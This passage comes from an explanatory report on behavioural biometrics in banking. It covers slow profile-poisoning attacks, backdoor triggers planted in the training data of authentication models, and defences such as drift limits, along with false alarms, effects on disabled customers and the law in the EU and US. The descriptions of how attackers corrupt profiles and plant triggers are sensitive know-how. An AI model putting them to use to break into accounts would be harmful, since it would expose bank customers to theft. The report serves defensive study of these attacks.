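Basing the profile on more past sessions also slows the intruder. If the bank averages all past sessions equally, each new one counts for less. The intruder in the example would need 19 sessions instead of ten if the profile started with ten sessions, and about 170 if it started with a hundred. But the profile would adapt just as slowly to a customer whose typing had really changed.

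Some systems store separate samples and accept any session close enough to one of them. In the example, a single accepted session at 230 ms would make 260 ms acceptable, and the customer could still log in as usual.

A thief who can already pass the check can take the money immediately, so they have little reason to spend weeks changing the profile. The attack makes more sense if the bank has a looser check for viewing a balance than for making a large payment, or if the thief wants long-term access. A profile can also shift by accident. If someone regularly uses a partner's account, the check may start to accept both people.

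### Attacks on typing and face profiles

In *Transforming animals in a cyber-behavioral biometric menagerie with Frog-Boiling attacks* (2012), Wang, Serwadda and colleagues gradually moved customers' typing profiles towards other typing patterns. "Frog-boiling" refers to the story that a frog won't notice if the water around it heats slowly. They used public data and some of the best typing checks then available. Equal error rates rose from 9.9–18.9% to 19.1–63.6%, depending on the target pattern. A rate above 50% means that the corrupted profiles matched impostors better than customers.

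*Vulnerability of Adaptive Strategies of Keystroke Dynamics Based Authentication* compares four kinds of attack on a system that recognises users by their typing and updates itself. Replayed recordings and artificial typing did the most damage. Errors increased with the share of attack samples, and the effect was stronger when attack samples outnumbered the customer's own. This fits the example above, in which the customer's visits partly reverse the changes the intruder caused.

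The best-known later study, *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019), describes a hypothetical attacker who fools a face recognition system by wearing a series of specially coloured glasses. The first pair makes the attacker look enough like the victim for the system to accept the picture and add it to the victim's profile. Each later pair disguises the attacker less, until the system accepts the attacker's bare face.

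They simulated this with photographs of 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. The attacker had one picture of the victim but didn't know what was in the stored profile. When the attacker knew which neural network the system used, the attack succeeded within ten attempts for over 70% of the pairs. When the attacker had to plan the attack on a different network, it succeeded for about 15%. The system wrongly rejected the victim about as often as before, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect anything. Systems that compared a new picture with the closest stored one were especially vulnerable, as in the typing example.

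These figures don't apply directly to typing or swiping. An intruder can try to type faster, without making glasses, but may find it hard to hit an exact rhythm. A person's behaviour also varies more from one session to the next, which could help hide an attack or make it less predictable.

### A hidden trigger

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training. The model works more or less normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Lovisotto and colleagues use the word more loosely, for an attack that needs no trigger once the profile has changed.

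In *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems*, Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in models that recognise phone users. Their data came from 51 people who typed, read text, browsed a picture gallery and tapped the screen while the phone recorded touches and motion.

The models learned from sets of three samples, two from the same person and one from somebody else. Training brought the first two closer together and pushed the third away. The attacker took some of the strangers' samples, put a fixed run of large values into the last five time steps, and relabelled those samples as the target customer's. The model then learned to associate those values with the customer. The attacker had to know the model's general design and be able to change its training data, but didn't need its internal settings.

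The table gives the results for one of the two model types, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes data in order.

| Task | Ordinary impostors accepted, clean model | Ordinary impostors accepted, backdoored model | Samples with the trigger accepted | Genuine sessions accepted, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 16% | 24% | 29% | 84% → 76% |
| Reading | 18% | 23% | 31% | 82% → 77% |
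| Gallery | 26% | 32% | 25% | 78% → 74% |
| Tapping | 33% | 40% | 41% | 66% → 63% |

Across both types of model, the trigger worked between 25% and 48% of the time. Lahrech and colleagues emphasise that the attack reduced accuracy less than evasion attacks did in their tests. But the trigger added little, and the attack seems mainly to have weakened models that were already weak. On the backdoored models, impostors without the trigger got in nearly as often as those with it, and in the gallery task they succeeded more often.

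It also affected genuine users. The models' AUC, the chance that a genuine session scores higher than an impostor's, fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and the share of genuine sessions they accepted fell by 3 to 9 points. A bank might well notice the extra rejections. Lahrech and colleagues say they altered only a "small fraction" of the training data but give no figure, so it is hard to judge how much access an attacker would need.

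To use such a backdoor against a bank, a thief would also have to send the trigger. A run of identical large values is unlikely to come from a finger on a screen, so the thief would probably need a modified app or malware that falsifies the sensor data. The bank could check for such values before passing the data to the model.

### Learning more carefully

A bank that stopped updating its customers' behavioural profiles would avoid these attacks but would soon reject more genuine customers. Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, found statistically significant changes in typing speed for two thirds of users over 110 days. Giot (2013), in *A New Protocol*, describes two errors that an updating system can make. It can include an impostor's samples, or it can lose the customer's own. Measures that keep out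 an impostor's samples tend to make the profile slower to reflect real changes in the customer's behaviour.

The bank can wait before it treats a payment as genuine in the shared model's training, so that customers have time to complain. But the model then learns late about new habits, such as a payment service that many customers have just started to use, and may flag them as suspicious. The bank can limit this drawback by learning from confirmed frauds at once and delaying only the payments that it presumes are genuine. The Milan team found little difference between weekly and two-weekly retraining, but it didn't test a longer wait for complaints.

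For stored profiles, the bank can set a stricter threshold for updating the profile than for granting access. In the typing example, it might accept sessions within 30 ms but learn only from those within 15 ms. Each intrusion would then move the average by at most 1.5 ms, so the intruder would need 20 sessions instead of 10. However, if an injury suddenly slowed a customer's typing by 20 ms, the bank would keep accepting their sessions but the profile would never adjust.

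A limit on total drift is firmer. If the average may never move more than 20 ms from its starting point, the intruder in the example can never type at 260 ms. Dibya and colleagues propose a softer version, which they call a trust anchor. Their system chooses among possible updates by the score

separation from impostors − *λ* × distance from the original reference,

where a larger *λ* makes the profile harder to move. Neither version can tell from the distance alone whether the person typing is an intruder or a customer whose hands have become stiffer with age.

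The direction of the changes can also help reveal an attack, because an attacker pushes a profile steadily towards one target, while many genuine changes are more random. When Lovisotto and colleagues checked whether successive updates pointed the same way, they detected over 99% of attacks by the second poisoned picture. The equal error rate for individual updates was between 5% and 8%, so the check would also have discarded about that share of genuine updates. That rate rose to between 11% and 15% when people put on glasses or sunglasses, which change every picture in a similar way. Wang (2020) proposes a comparable check for typing, based on the correlation between successive samples, which might also discard genuine updates from customers who gradually learn to type faster.

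The bank can also require a strong identity check before it updates a profile. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, which asks for a PIN or password before it updates a face profile. Malware can steal a PIN, so a separate device such as a card reader would be safer, but many customers use one only occasionally. If a customer uses the reader every two months, the profile will often be several weeks old, and typing profiles become much less accurate in that time. The bank could ask for the strong check more often, but this would reduce the convenience that behavioural biometrics are supposed to provide.

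To defend against backdoors and altered labels, the bank needs to control its training data. It can restrict who may change a label, keep a record of every change, and check data from suppliers before using it. It can also keep a set of cases that staff have verified and test each retrained model on them before launch. If the new model does worse, the bank can keep the old one. This test would catch a general loss of accuracy, like the one in the backdoor experiment, more easily than a change that affects 30 customers out of 58,000. The test also takes staff time, and the verified cases become outdated.

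### No known case at a bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, lists data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) among the challenges of advanced AI, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The warning is about a risk to AI in general.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no attack has happened. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) describes a survey that found financial authorities lack data on emerging harms from AI. Banks seldom publish the details of frauds. A bank that found an intruder in an account might record the cause as a stolen password and never check whether the stored profile had changed. Still, criminals may have had little reason to try poisoning, because taking over a customer's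 phone or persuading the customer to pay is a faster way to steal.

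## Who is wrongly blocked or refused?

Nearly everyone stopped by a behavioural fraud check is a genuine customer, because so few sessions are fraudulent. An injury, an illness, a new phone or exercise can make a customer's behaviour look like a stranger's. In tests on thousands of typists, error rates differed somewhat between men and women and between age groups, but very little research covers disabled customers. Wrongful refusals of credit are harder to count, because a lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid.

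### False alarms outnumber frauds

Suppose that 50 of a bank's million sessions are fraudulent. Its system catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine sessions. The number of alerts is

50 × 0.95 + 999,950 × 0.005 ≈ 5,050.

Only about 48 of these alerts, or 0.9%, are actual frauds. Cutting the false alarms by 90% would raise that share to nearly 9%, compared with 1% from catching all 50 frauds.

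If every session carried the same 0.5% risk of a false alarm, a customer who logs in 20 times a month would have a 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10% chance of at least one false alarm each month. In reality the risk is uneven, and people with irregular habits may fail repeatedly while those with regular habits may never have a problem.

Stricter thresholds stop more thieves but also many more customers. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the Keystroke Verification Challenge, a public competition using sentences typed by more than 185,000 people. The table shows how often the winning system rejected genuine users at three thresholds, and how many of the bank's 50 thieves would get in.

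| False acceptance rate | Thieves who get in, out of 50 | Genuine sessions rejected, desktop | Genuine sessions rejected, phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.51% | 0.60% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 11.96% | 17.44% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 44.17% | 63.62% |

On desktop computers, moving from the first threshold to the second would keep out four or five more thieves and reject about 114,500 more genuine sessions, or roughly 25,000 for each extra thief kept out.

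The impostors in the competition typed in their usual way. Keeping out imitators takes an even stricter threshold. In the earlier typing example, a bank that accepts average gaps of up to 225 ms rejects 7% of the customer's sessions and accepts 31% of strangers'. If thieves practise until their average gap falls from 240 ms to 210 ms, the bank has to lower its limit to 195 ms to keep their success rate at 31%, and it then rejects 31% of the customer's own sessions. If the bank tightens its threshold for everyone, it also rejects more sessions from customers whom nobody is trying to imitate.

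The competition probably makes typing checks look better than they would be in a bank. Each person typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device, so the test left out most of the reasons typing behaviour changes. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* tested short passwords over eight weeks and reported far worse results. With false acceptance held to 1%, the best of its four methods rejected 80% of genuine attempts. But a password of 6 to 12 characters reveals much less than a sentence, and the models had far fewer people to learn from. A bank that used either system alone at this threshold would wrongly reject a great many customers.

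A separate threshold for each customer might help. In the competition, it reduced the winner's equal error rate on desktop computers from 3.33% to 0.77%. But Stragapede and colleagues calculated each person's best threshold from the same sessions they used to measure the errors, including the impostors' sessions. A bank has no such recordings of future thieves, so it would probably see a smaller improvement.

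### Why a customer's behaviour changes

Plurilock, which sells behavioural checks, says on its *Frequently Asked Question* page that an injury, an illness or new hardware will probably make its system refuse to confirm the user's identity. TypingDNA, which sells typing checks, lists a broken hand, a different keyboard and too much coffee as possible causes of a failed check. It recommends a second security factor so that the customer can still log in.

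In a study of 111 people, Gupta, Muralidharan and Gao found that everyday conditions such as background music, exercise and playing games raised the false rejection rate of two typing checks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points for one and 5.0 for the other. If a million genuine sessions took place in such conditions, the smaller increase would mean 36,000 more rejections. *The utility of behavioral biometrics in user authentication and demographic characteristic detection*, a review of the research, lists stress and distraction among the things that make typing checks less accurate. Both are likely when someone has to make an urgent payment.

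During one eight-week password experiment, a Covid-19 lockdown forced participants to switch from university computers to their own. The change of keyboard added about half a percentage point to the error rate, less than expected, while each week after enrolment added 1.7 points.

A new phone may cause more trouble. Cukic, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Touch gesture-based authentication on mobile devices*, found that posture, device size and device configuration all significantly affected touch checks. Georgiev and colleagues pointed out that different phones also measure the same touch differently. A thief with a stolen password also appears on an unfamiliar phone, so the bank most needs the behavioural check on new phones, where the stored profile is least reliable.

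Illness can change both a person's usual typing rhythm and how much it varies. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* combines the results of many studies that tried to detect illness from typing. On average, the models correctly identified 86% of people with Parkinson's disease and 83% of people without it. The results for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment were similar.

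These studies compared different people, so they don't show how many customers would fail a check after falling ill. If someone already had Parkinson's when the bank created their profile, the profile would include the effects of the disease. But a customer whose typing varies from day to day is hard to recognise even with an up-to-date profile.

In *Day-to-day variability in naturalistic key-hold duration*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how long 73 people with Parkinson's held down keys while using their own computers as usual. They calculated each person's average hold time for each day, then how much those daily averages varied. After adjustment for age, sex and other differences, the daily averages of people who described the disease's impact as severe varied 1.7 times as much as those of people who called it mild. The two groups' average hold times were not clearly different.

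If two bank customers, one a mild case and one a severe case, usually held keys for 120 ms, the variation found in the study would affect them differently. The standard deviation of the daily averages was typically 5.5% of the mean for mild cases and 9.1% for severe ones, or 6.6 ms and 10.9 ms for these customers. If the bank rejected typing on any day when the average was more than 13 ms from the customer's usual figure, it would reject the mild case on about 5% of days and the severe case on about 23%, assuming the daily averages follow a bell curve. These figures are only an illustration, because Wang and colleagues did not test authentication and only ten participants reported a severe impact.

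A customer's behaviour can also appear to change because somebody else is using the phone. A husband may pay a bill from his wife's account, or a daughter may help her father with a transfer. None of these studies measured how often sharing causes a false alarm. If a bank's rules forbid sharing, it could hardly call the alarm a mistake, but the customer may still have wanted the payment to go through.

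### Age, sex and handedness

The Keystroke Verification Challenge provides some of the best public evidence on group differences, because it tested 15,000 people on desktops and 5,000 on phones. The table shows the winning system's errors for adults, calculated from the published accuracy figures. Each group contains equal numbers of men and women.

| Age | Men and women tested, desktop | Errors, men | Errors, women | Men and women tested, phone | Errors, men | Errors, women |
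|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–26 | 1,861 each | 3.2% | 3.5% | 843 each | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| 27–35 | 1,861 each | 3.4% | 3.8% | 547 each | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 36–44 | 536 each | 4.0% | 4.3% | 156 each | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| 45–79 | 296 each | 3.8% | 5.6% | 82 each | 2.6% | 4.7% |

The system made more errors with women than with men in every adult age group. Stragapede and colleagues consider the differences small compared with those in face recognition, though not negligible. On phones, the error rate for women aged 18–26 was 5.0%, nearly twice the 2.6% for men aged 45–79. One of the study's measures makes this gap look small because it divides the highest accuracy of any group by the lowest, which gives 97.4 / 95.0 = 1.025, where 1 would mean equal accuracy.

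These figures don't show whether women were locked out more often, because they combine wrongful rejections with wrongful acceptances. The researchers tested each person with 10 genuine sessions and 20 impostor sessions, so the extra errors could be women rejected, impostors accepted in their place, or both. A bank would need the two rates separately, because rejecting a customer inconveniences her, while accepting an impostor exposes her to theft.

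The reason for the difference is unclear. A shortage of women in the training data can't explain the gap among the oldest desktop users, since that data contained more than four times as many women as men aged 45–79.

Age had no consistent effect. Errors were somewhat more common among older people on desktop computers, but on phones the oldest men had the fewest errors. Yet *What If My Face Gets Scanned Without Consent* (2026), a study of older adults and biometric payments, cites research that found mobile authentication worked less well for older people, partly because of reduced mobility and dexterity. The competition may have missed this effect because its participants came from an online typing test, which people with stiff or shaky hands might well avoid. Its oldest group also combined people in their forties with people in their seventies and included nobody over 79.

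Age may matter more when a bank has no stored profile of an applicant and compares them with people in general. *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a study in which people aged 16–29 typed faster than other age groups. If a bank treats slow entry of a date of birth as a sign that someone is copying it from a stolen list, it may suspect older applicants more often than younger ones.

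Handedness could matter too. In *Keystroke dynamics and fairness*, Sanon compared results by age, sex and handedness in a small dataset and found the least fair results for handedness. But only 11% of the sample was left-handed, and Sanon doesn't give error rates for each group, so readers can't tell how much worse the system was for left-handed people.

The competition's data did not record disability. Little public research seems to compare the error rates of touch checks by age or sex, and even less by disability. A bank could fill part of this gap by recording how often customers in different groups fail its checks and later prove they are genuine. It might need to ask some customers about their health, and many would prefer not to answer.

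### Screen readers and other accessibility tools

A screen reader reads the screen aloud so that a blind person can use the phone. On Android, the user typically explores the screen by touch and double-taps to press the selected button. The screen reader may pass this to the app as a command, so the app has no ordinary tap to measure. People who dictate text or control the phone by voice may also fill in a whole field at once. All this can look like banking malware in behavioural data, because the malware abuses the Android accessibility service that screen readers use.

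There is therefore good reason to expect false alarms, but no public study seems to have measured how often behavioural checks flag people who use these tools. The available evidence concerns other parts of the security process. UsableNet, an accessibility company, published an account by a blind customer whose bank flagged their activity as suspicious because of an unlabelled button. The bank put their credit card on hold, marked their phone number as invalid and cut off their access to the app. The customer spent hours on the phone and eventually had to visit a branch. A badly designed screen caused the problem, not a behavioural score, but a false alarm from a behavioural check could lead to the same trouble.

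A false alarm is also harder to clear up when a disabled customer can't use the follow-up check, such as a one-time code or a face scan. Biometric Update's *AI fraud crackdown risks locking blind users out of biometric identity systems* describes a study in which blind and low-vision people could use Apple's Face ID, which guides the user with sound or vibration, but found face scans that relied on visual instructions effectively unusable. In a survey of disabled people by Fable, an accessibility company, 39% found authentication apps challenging and 36% had trouble with two-factor checks. An accessibility consultant warns in American Banker's *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore* that security measures create risks of their own when genuine customers can't use them.

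The Internet Society's *Digital Coercion* (2026) reports that inaccessible banking forces blind people to depend on helpers. In one case, a man who had helped with a single cash withdrawal tried to make himself a permanent go-between. If a helper also operates the banking app, the bank records the helper's behaviour and may reject the session.

A bank could reduce false alarms by keeping a separate profile for sessions in which the customer uses a screen reader. That would be safer than exempting those sessions from behavioural checks, because malware can run on a phone that also has a genuine screen reader. But a small bank might have too few screen-reader users to test the system and measure its errors reliably.

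### Mistakes that a lender never sees

When a bank wrongly blocks a session, the customer can complain and prove who they are, but someone wrongly refused a loan can't prove that they would have repaid it.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and the lender accepts 700. If 35 of those 700 default, the lender can count those mistakes. If 240 of the 300 people it refused would have repaid, it made 240 more mistakes, but its records don't show them. It then trains its next model only on the 700 people it accepted. If the lender refuses everyone with a certain habit, it will never collect the data that could show the habit was harmless.

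Lenders use methods called reject inference to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. One method uses the lender's existing model to predict each refused applicant's outcome, so it may repeat that model's mistakes. Another checks how the applicant repaid a loan from a different lender. This covers only people who got a loan elsewhere, and they may have paid a higher interest rate that made default more likely.

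Reject inference estimates how refused applicants would have repaid. Empirical studies have found little evidence that the established methods improve credit models, according to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) explains why it is difficult to do better. In the most important case, refused applicants differ from accepted ones in ways that affect repayment but do not appear in the data. Any estimate then depends on expert judgement that the lender can't test.

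A lender could estimate how many of the people it refuses would have repaid by approving a random sample of them. If it lent to 1,000 of them and 20% defaulted, it would know the default rate of the refused group to within about 2.5 percentage points. At a loss of £400 per default, this would cost £80,000, less the interest from the 800 who repaid. Small loans keep the cost down, but the lender also has to consider the harm to people who end up with debts they can't repay.

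Behavioural data add a particular risk of wrongful refusal because a habit may be a proxy for a person's circumstances. Nurses, cleaners and drivers who work at night may open a banking app at 3 a.m. just as others do at lunchtime. Someone may keep an old phone because they are poor, or because it still works. Revolut's model features include the share of sessions at night. Customers who ordered from the German furniture shop at night defaulted about twice as often as the average customer, but 98% of them paid.

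Suppose that half of the shop's night-time customers were shift workers who defaulted at its overall rate of 0.94%. Night-time orders had a default rate of 1.97%, so the other half would have defaulted at 3%. A model that uses only the time of the order would give both groups the same score, which would make the shift workers look about twice as risky as they are. This split is invented, and neither Revolut's paper nor the study of the shop appears to have tested whether night-time activity is a proxy for shift work.

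Dropping the time of day from the model might not solve the problem, because other features, such as the usual interval between sessions, could carry some of the same information. The lender could instead add direct evidence of income and regular bill payments, so that the model relies less on habits. It could also check whether accepted night workers repaid more often than other borrowers with the same score. If they did, their scores were probably too low.

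### What each mistake costs

A missed fraud can cost a customer their savings, at least until the bank refunds them. A false alarm may delay the customer by only a few seconds if the bank asks for a code they can easily provide, but it does far more harm if the bank freezes the account.

*Property completion delayed by frozen digital bank account* (Loc, 2026) reports that Revolut suspended a customer's account for nearly three weeks during a "routine security review". The account held £37,000 for a house purchase in Oxfordshire, which the freeze threatened to delay. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) describes a longer case in San Diego. Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business, says Bank of America closed the business's account with about $50,000 in it. He was still trying to get the money back 18 months later and has sued the bank.

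Banks also freeze accounts for reasons unrelated to behavioural biometrics, such as suspected money laundering, so these two cases illustrate the harm a freeze can do, but not how often a behavioural check causes one.

Banks have a reasonable case for accepting some false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real fraud, *L* the loss that the bank would prevent by acting on it, and *c* the cost of acting against a genuine customer. Acting is worthwhile if

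*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

In the example at the start, the bank raised about 5,000 false alarms to catch about 48 frauds. If each fraud would have cost £2,000, the system prevented about £95,000 in losses. If each false alarm leads to a quick extra check that costs the customer and the bank £1 in time and trouble, the total cost is £5,000, and the bank should clearly make the check. If each leads to a freeze that costs them £100, the total is £500,000, over five times the losses prevented. At these figures, a freeze is worthwhile only if at least 1 alert in 21 is a real fraud.

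However, the bank may underestimate *c*. It sees its own refunds and call-centre wages, but the customer bears most of the loss from a failed house purchase or a missed payroll. The bank may also leave out customers who move to another bank without complaining.

Freezing only part of an account would also reduce the harm to customers who are wrongly blocked. In September 2026, the Reserve Bank of India proposed that banks freeze only the disputed money in suspected cyber-fraud cases, according to the Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?*. Customers could still pay rent and buy food with the rest. They would have 20 days to prove that their transactions were genuine before the matter went to the police, which may be short for someone who is ill or needs documents from abroad.

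In lending, the two mistakes have different costs for the firm. Suppose that a £1,000 loan earns £100 in interest if the borrower repays and loses £600 if the borrower defaults. The lender breaks even when the probability of default is

100 / (100 + 600) = 14%.

A lender that refuses anyone with more than about a one-in-seven chance of defaulting will refuse many people who would have repaid, even if its probabilities are perfectly accurate. About six in seven of the applicants just above that threshold would have repaid. A wrongful refusal costs the lender £100 in lost profit, while the applicant may have to borrow at a higher rate or go without a car they need for work.

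The time it takes to correct a mistake also matters. When Plurilock's system wrongly rejects someone, an administrator can mark the rejection as a false alarm, and the system starts to learn the new behaviour. Staff can also reset the profile. This helps a customer with an injured hand, but a thief who persuades staff that they are the customer may get their own behaviour added to the profile. A correction therefore needs the same strong identity check as any other profile update, and the customer has to be able to complete it.

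## What does the law require of banks and lenders?

From December 2027, lenders in the EU will have to protect their credit-scoring models against evasion and poisoning, but fraud models are exempt. Banks still have a reason to make fraud checks work, because they usually have to refund a customer when a thief gets into the account. If a scammer persuades the customer to make the payment, the refund depends on the country and sometimes on who the scammer claimed to be. Lenders also have to explain why they refuse credit, even when the explanation could help someone game the score.

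### Keeping models secure

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that name the attacks researchers study. It requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to guard, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks. In the experiments on loan data, models trained to resist one attack often failed against another, so a lender's model could pass a test against one attack and remain vulnerable to others.

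Article 15 is aimed at unauthorised outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses. That would include a borrower who hacks an app to send false events, but probably not one who really does open the app more regularly, because the data are accurate and anyone may use the app that way.

Under the Act, AI that assesses an individual's creditworthiness is high-risk, but AI that detects financial fraud is not. The Act's separate list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm a claimed identity, so a typing check at login is not high-risk either.

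Models of first-party fraud are hard to classify. Bal's "no intent to pay" label, for example, also covers borrowers who lost their jobs. A lender could describe a model trained on that label as fraud detection and avoid the high-risk duties, even though the model predicts default and helps decide who gets a loan. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

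The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them for credit assessment until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same start date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

Fraud models still come under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to manage the risks to their IT systems, test those systems and report major incidents. But these duties are general, and a bank could meet many of them without testing its behavioural model against adversarial attacks.

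US bank supervisors have made their guidance less prescriptive. On 17 April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

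The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", according to a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation release quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Examiners can still criticise a bank if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026).

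The guidance covers conventional machine-learning models but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It would therefore apply to a model that scores typing behaviour, but not to an AI agent that investigates the model's alerts. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to seek public comment on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

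### When behaviour counts as proof of identity

EU banks must normally use strong customer authentication when someone logs in to an account or makes an electronic payment. This means checking at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, which the law calls inherence.

In a June 2019 opinion, the European Banking Authority (EBA) accepted that inherence can include behaviour, such as typing rhythm and the angle at which a person holds the phone. A memorised swipe pattern doesn't qualify, because it is something the customer knows. The EBA's definition covers behavioural processes "created by the body", so a habit of checking the balance at midnight presumably doesn't qualify either.

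EU technical standards also require a "very low probability" that a stranger will pass the check, but they don't give a figure. The winning system in the typing competition rejected about 17% of genuine phone sessions when it accepted 1% of impostors. A bank that used typing as one of its two required factors could therefore struggle to meet the standard without locking out many customers. It can avoid this problem by using a password and a registered phone as the two factors, and behaviour as additional evidence.

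The EU is close to replacing the current rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026). Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably from late 2028.

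Under the agreed text from the Council of the European Union (2026), a bank could use two inherence factors, such as a face scan and typing rhythm, if it shows its supervisor that they are independent. Suppose that each check accepts 1% of impostors. If the errors are unrelated, an impostor passes both

1% × 1% = 0.01%

of the time. But if an impostor who passes one check has a 50% chance of passing the other, the figure is 0.5%, which is 50 times as high. Typing rhythm and phone motion could be a risky pair, since malware on the phone might record both at once.

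The regulation also requires banks to check every payment for signs of fraud before carrying it out. They may use the customer's typical behaviour, past payments, and session and device details. They must look for signs of malware and for abnormal use of any software they provide, which would include a banking app. The EBA has a year from the regulation's entry into force to draft the technical requirements, and the regulation encourages it to build on behavioural data.

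Another provision could hinder criminals who install the bank's app on their own phone or add a second copy to the victim's. When someone activates the app remotely, the bank must delay the activation by four hours and notify the customer through different channels. The delay doesn't apply to new customers, and existing customers can shorten it or opt out. Malware could also hide notifications sent to the infected phone, so the bank would do better to use at least one channel that doesn't rely on that phone.

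Banks must also offer every customer, including disabled people, a suitable and free way to authenticate, and may not rely on a single method. A customer who fails a typing check because of a tremor or a screen reader would therefore have a right to an alternative.

### What a lender has to explain

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The law gives the automatic refusal of an online loan as an example. A lender may make such a decision if, for instance, it is necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented. The applicant can then ask for a person to review the decision and can contest it. Other articles entitle the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

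In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had argued that it only supplied a number. If the Court had accepted that argument, the bureau could have denied making any decision, and the lender could have said it didn't know how the score worked. The Court's reasoning would probably also apply to a vendor that scores borrowers on their phone use.

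*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used their personal data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might.

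For app event data, such an explanation might read: "You used the app at irregular intervals. If you had used it every week, your score would have been high enough." An honest applicant can use this to contest the decision, but a dishonest one can also learn from it what to change. An explanation of one refusal reveals less than the full formula that participants saw in the Kenyan experiment, though applicants can compare explanations.

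A lender that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the lender's interests against the applicant's. The Court wasn't asked about applicants gaming the model. The GDPR allows national laws to restrict access to information in order to prevent crime, which could protect some details of a fraud model. The case for restricting access is much weaker for a credit score, because using an app more regularly to raise the score isn't a crime.

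US law requires less detail. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell an applicant of a refusal within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious, but doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant.

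A US lender could therefore give "regularity of app use" as a reason without saying which pattern it preferred. Applicants might then change their behaviour in the wrong direction, as many participants in Kenya did when they couldn't see the formula. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2023 circular that a lender cutting a credit limit because of someone's spending would probably have to describe the specific behaviour, not just write "purchasing history". Regulation B has no general exception for trade secrets or the risk of gaming.

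Choosing the principal reasons is also a technical problem. In a simple formula, a lender can add up how many points each habit subtracted from the applicant's score. In a model made of many decision trees, the effect of night-time use may depend on how often the person abandons forms, and two reasonable methods can rank the reasons differently. A lender should at least check that changing the stated habit would have changed the score.

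The current EU directive requires a bank that blocks a payment card or app to tell the customer why, unless doing so would compromise security. The new regulation removes that exception, so the bank can withhold its reasons only where another law prohibits disclosing them. The bank must also review the block within two business days. The regulation requires "specific reasons" but doesn't define how specific they must be. Telling a thief "Your typing was unusual" would help them much less than telling them how many milliseconds it differed from the stored profile.

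### What apps may collect

Under the GDPR, typing and swiping data count as biometric data only when technical processing allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Stricter rules apply when a firm processes biometric data to identify someone uniquely. The firm then needs one of a few special grounds, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Whether behavioural data counts as biometric depends more on how a bank uses it than on what it measures. A bank is probably processing biometric data if it compares a customer's typing with a stored profile, but probably not if it measures typing speed only to detect bots. Logs of the screens that someone opened are personal data but not normally biometric.

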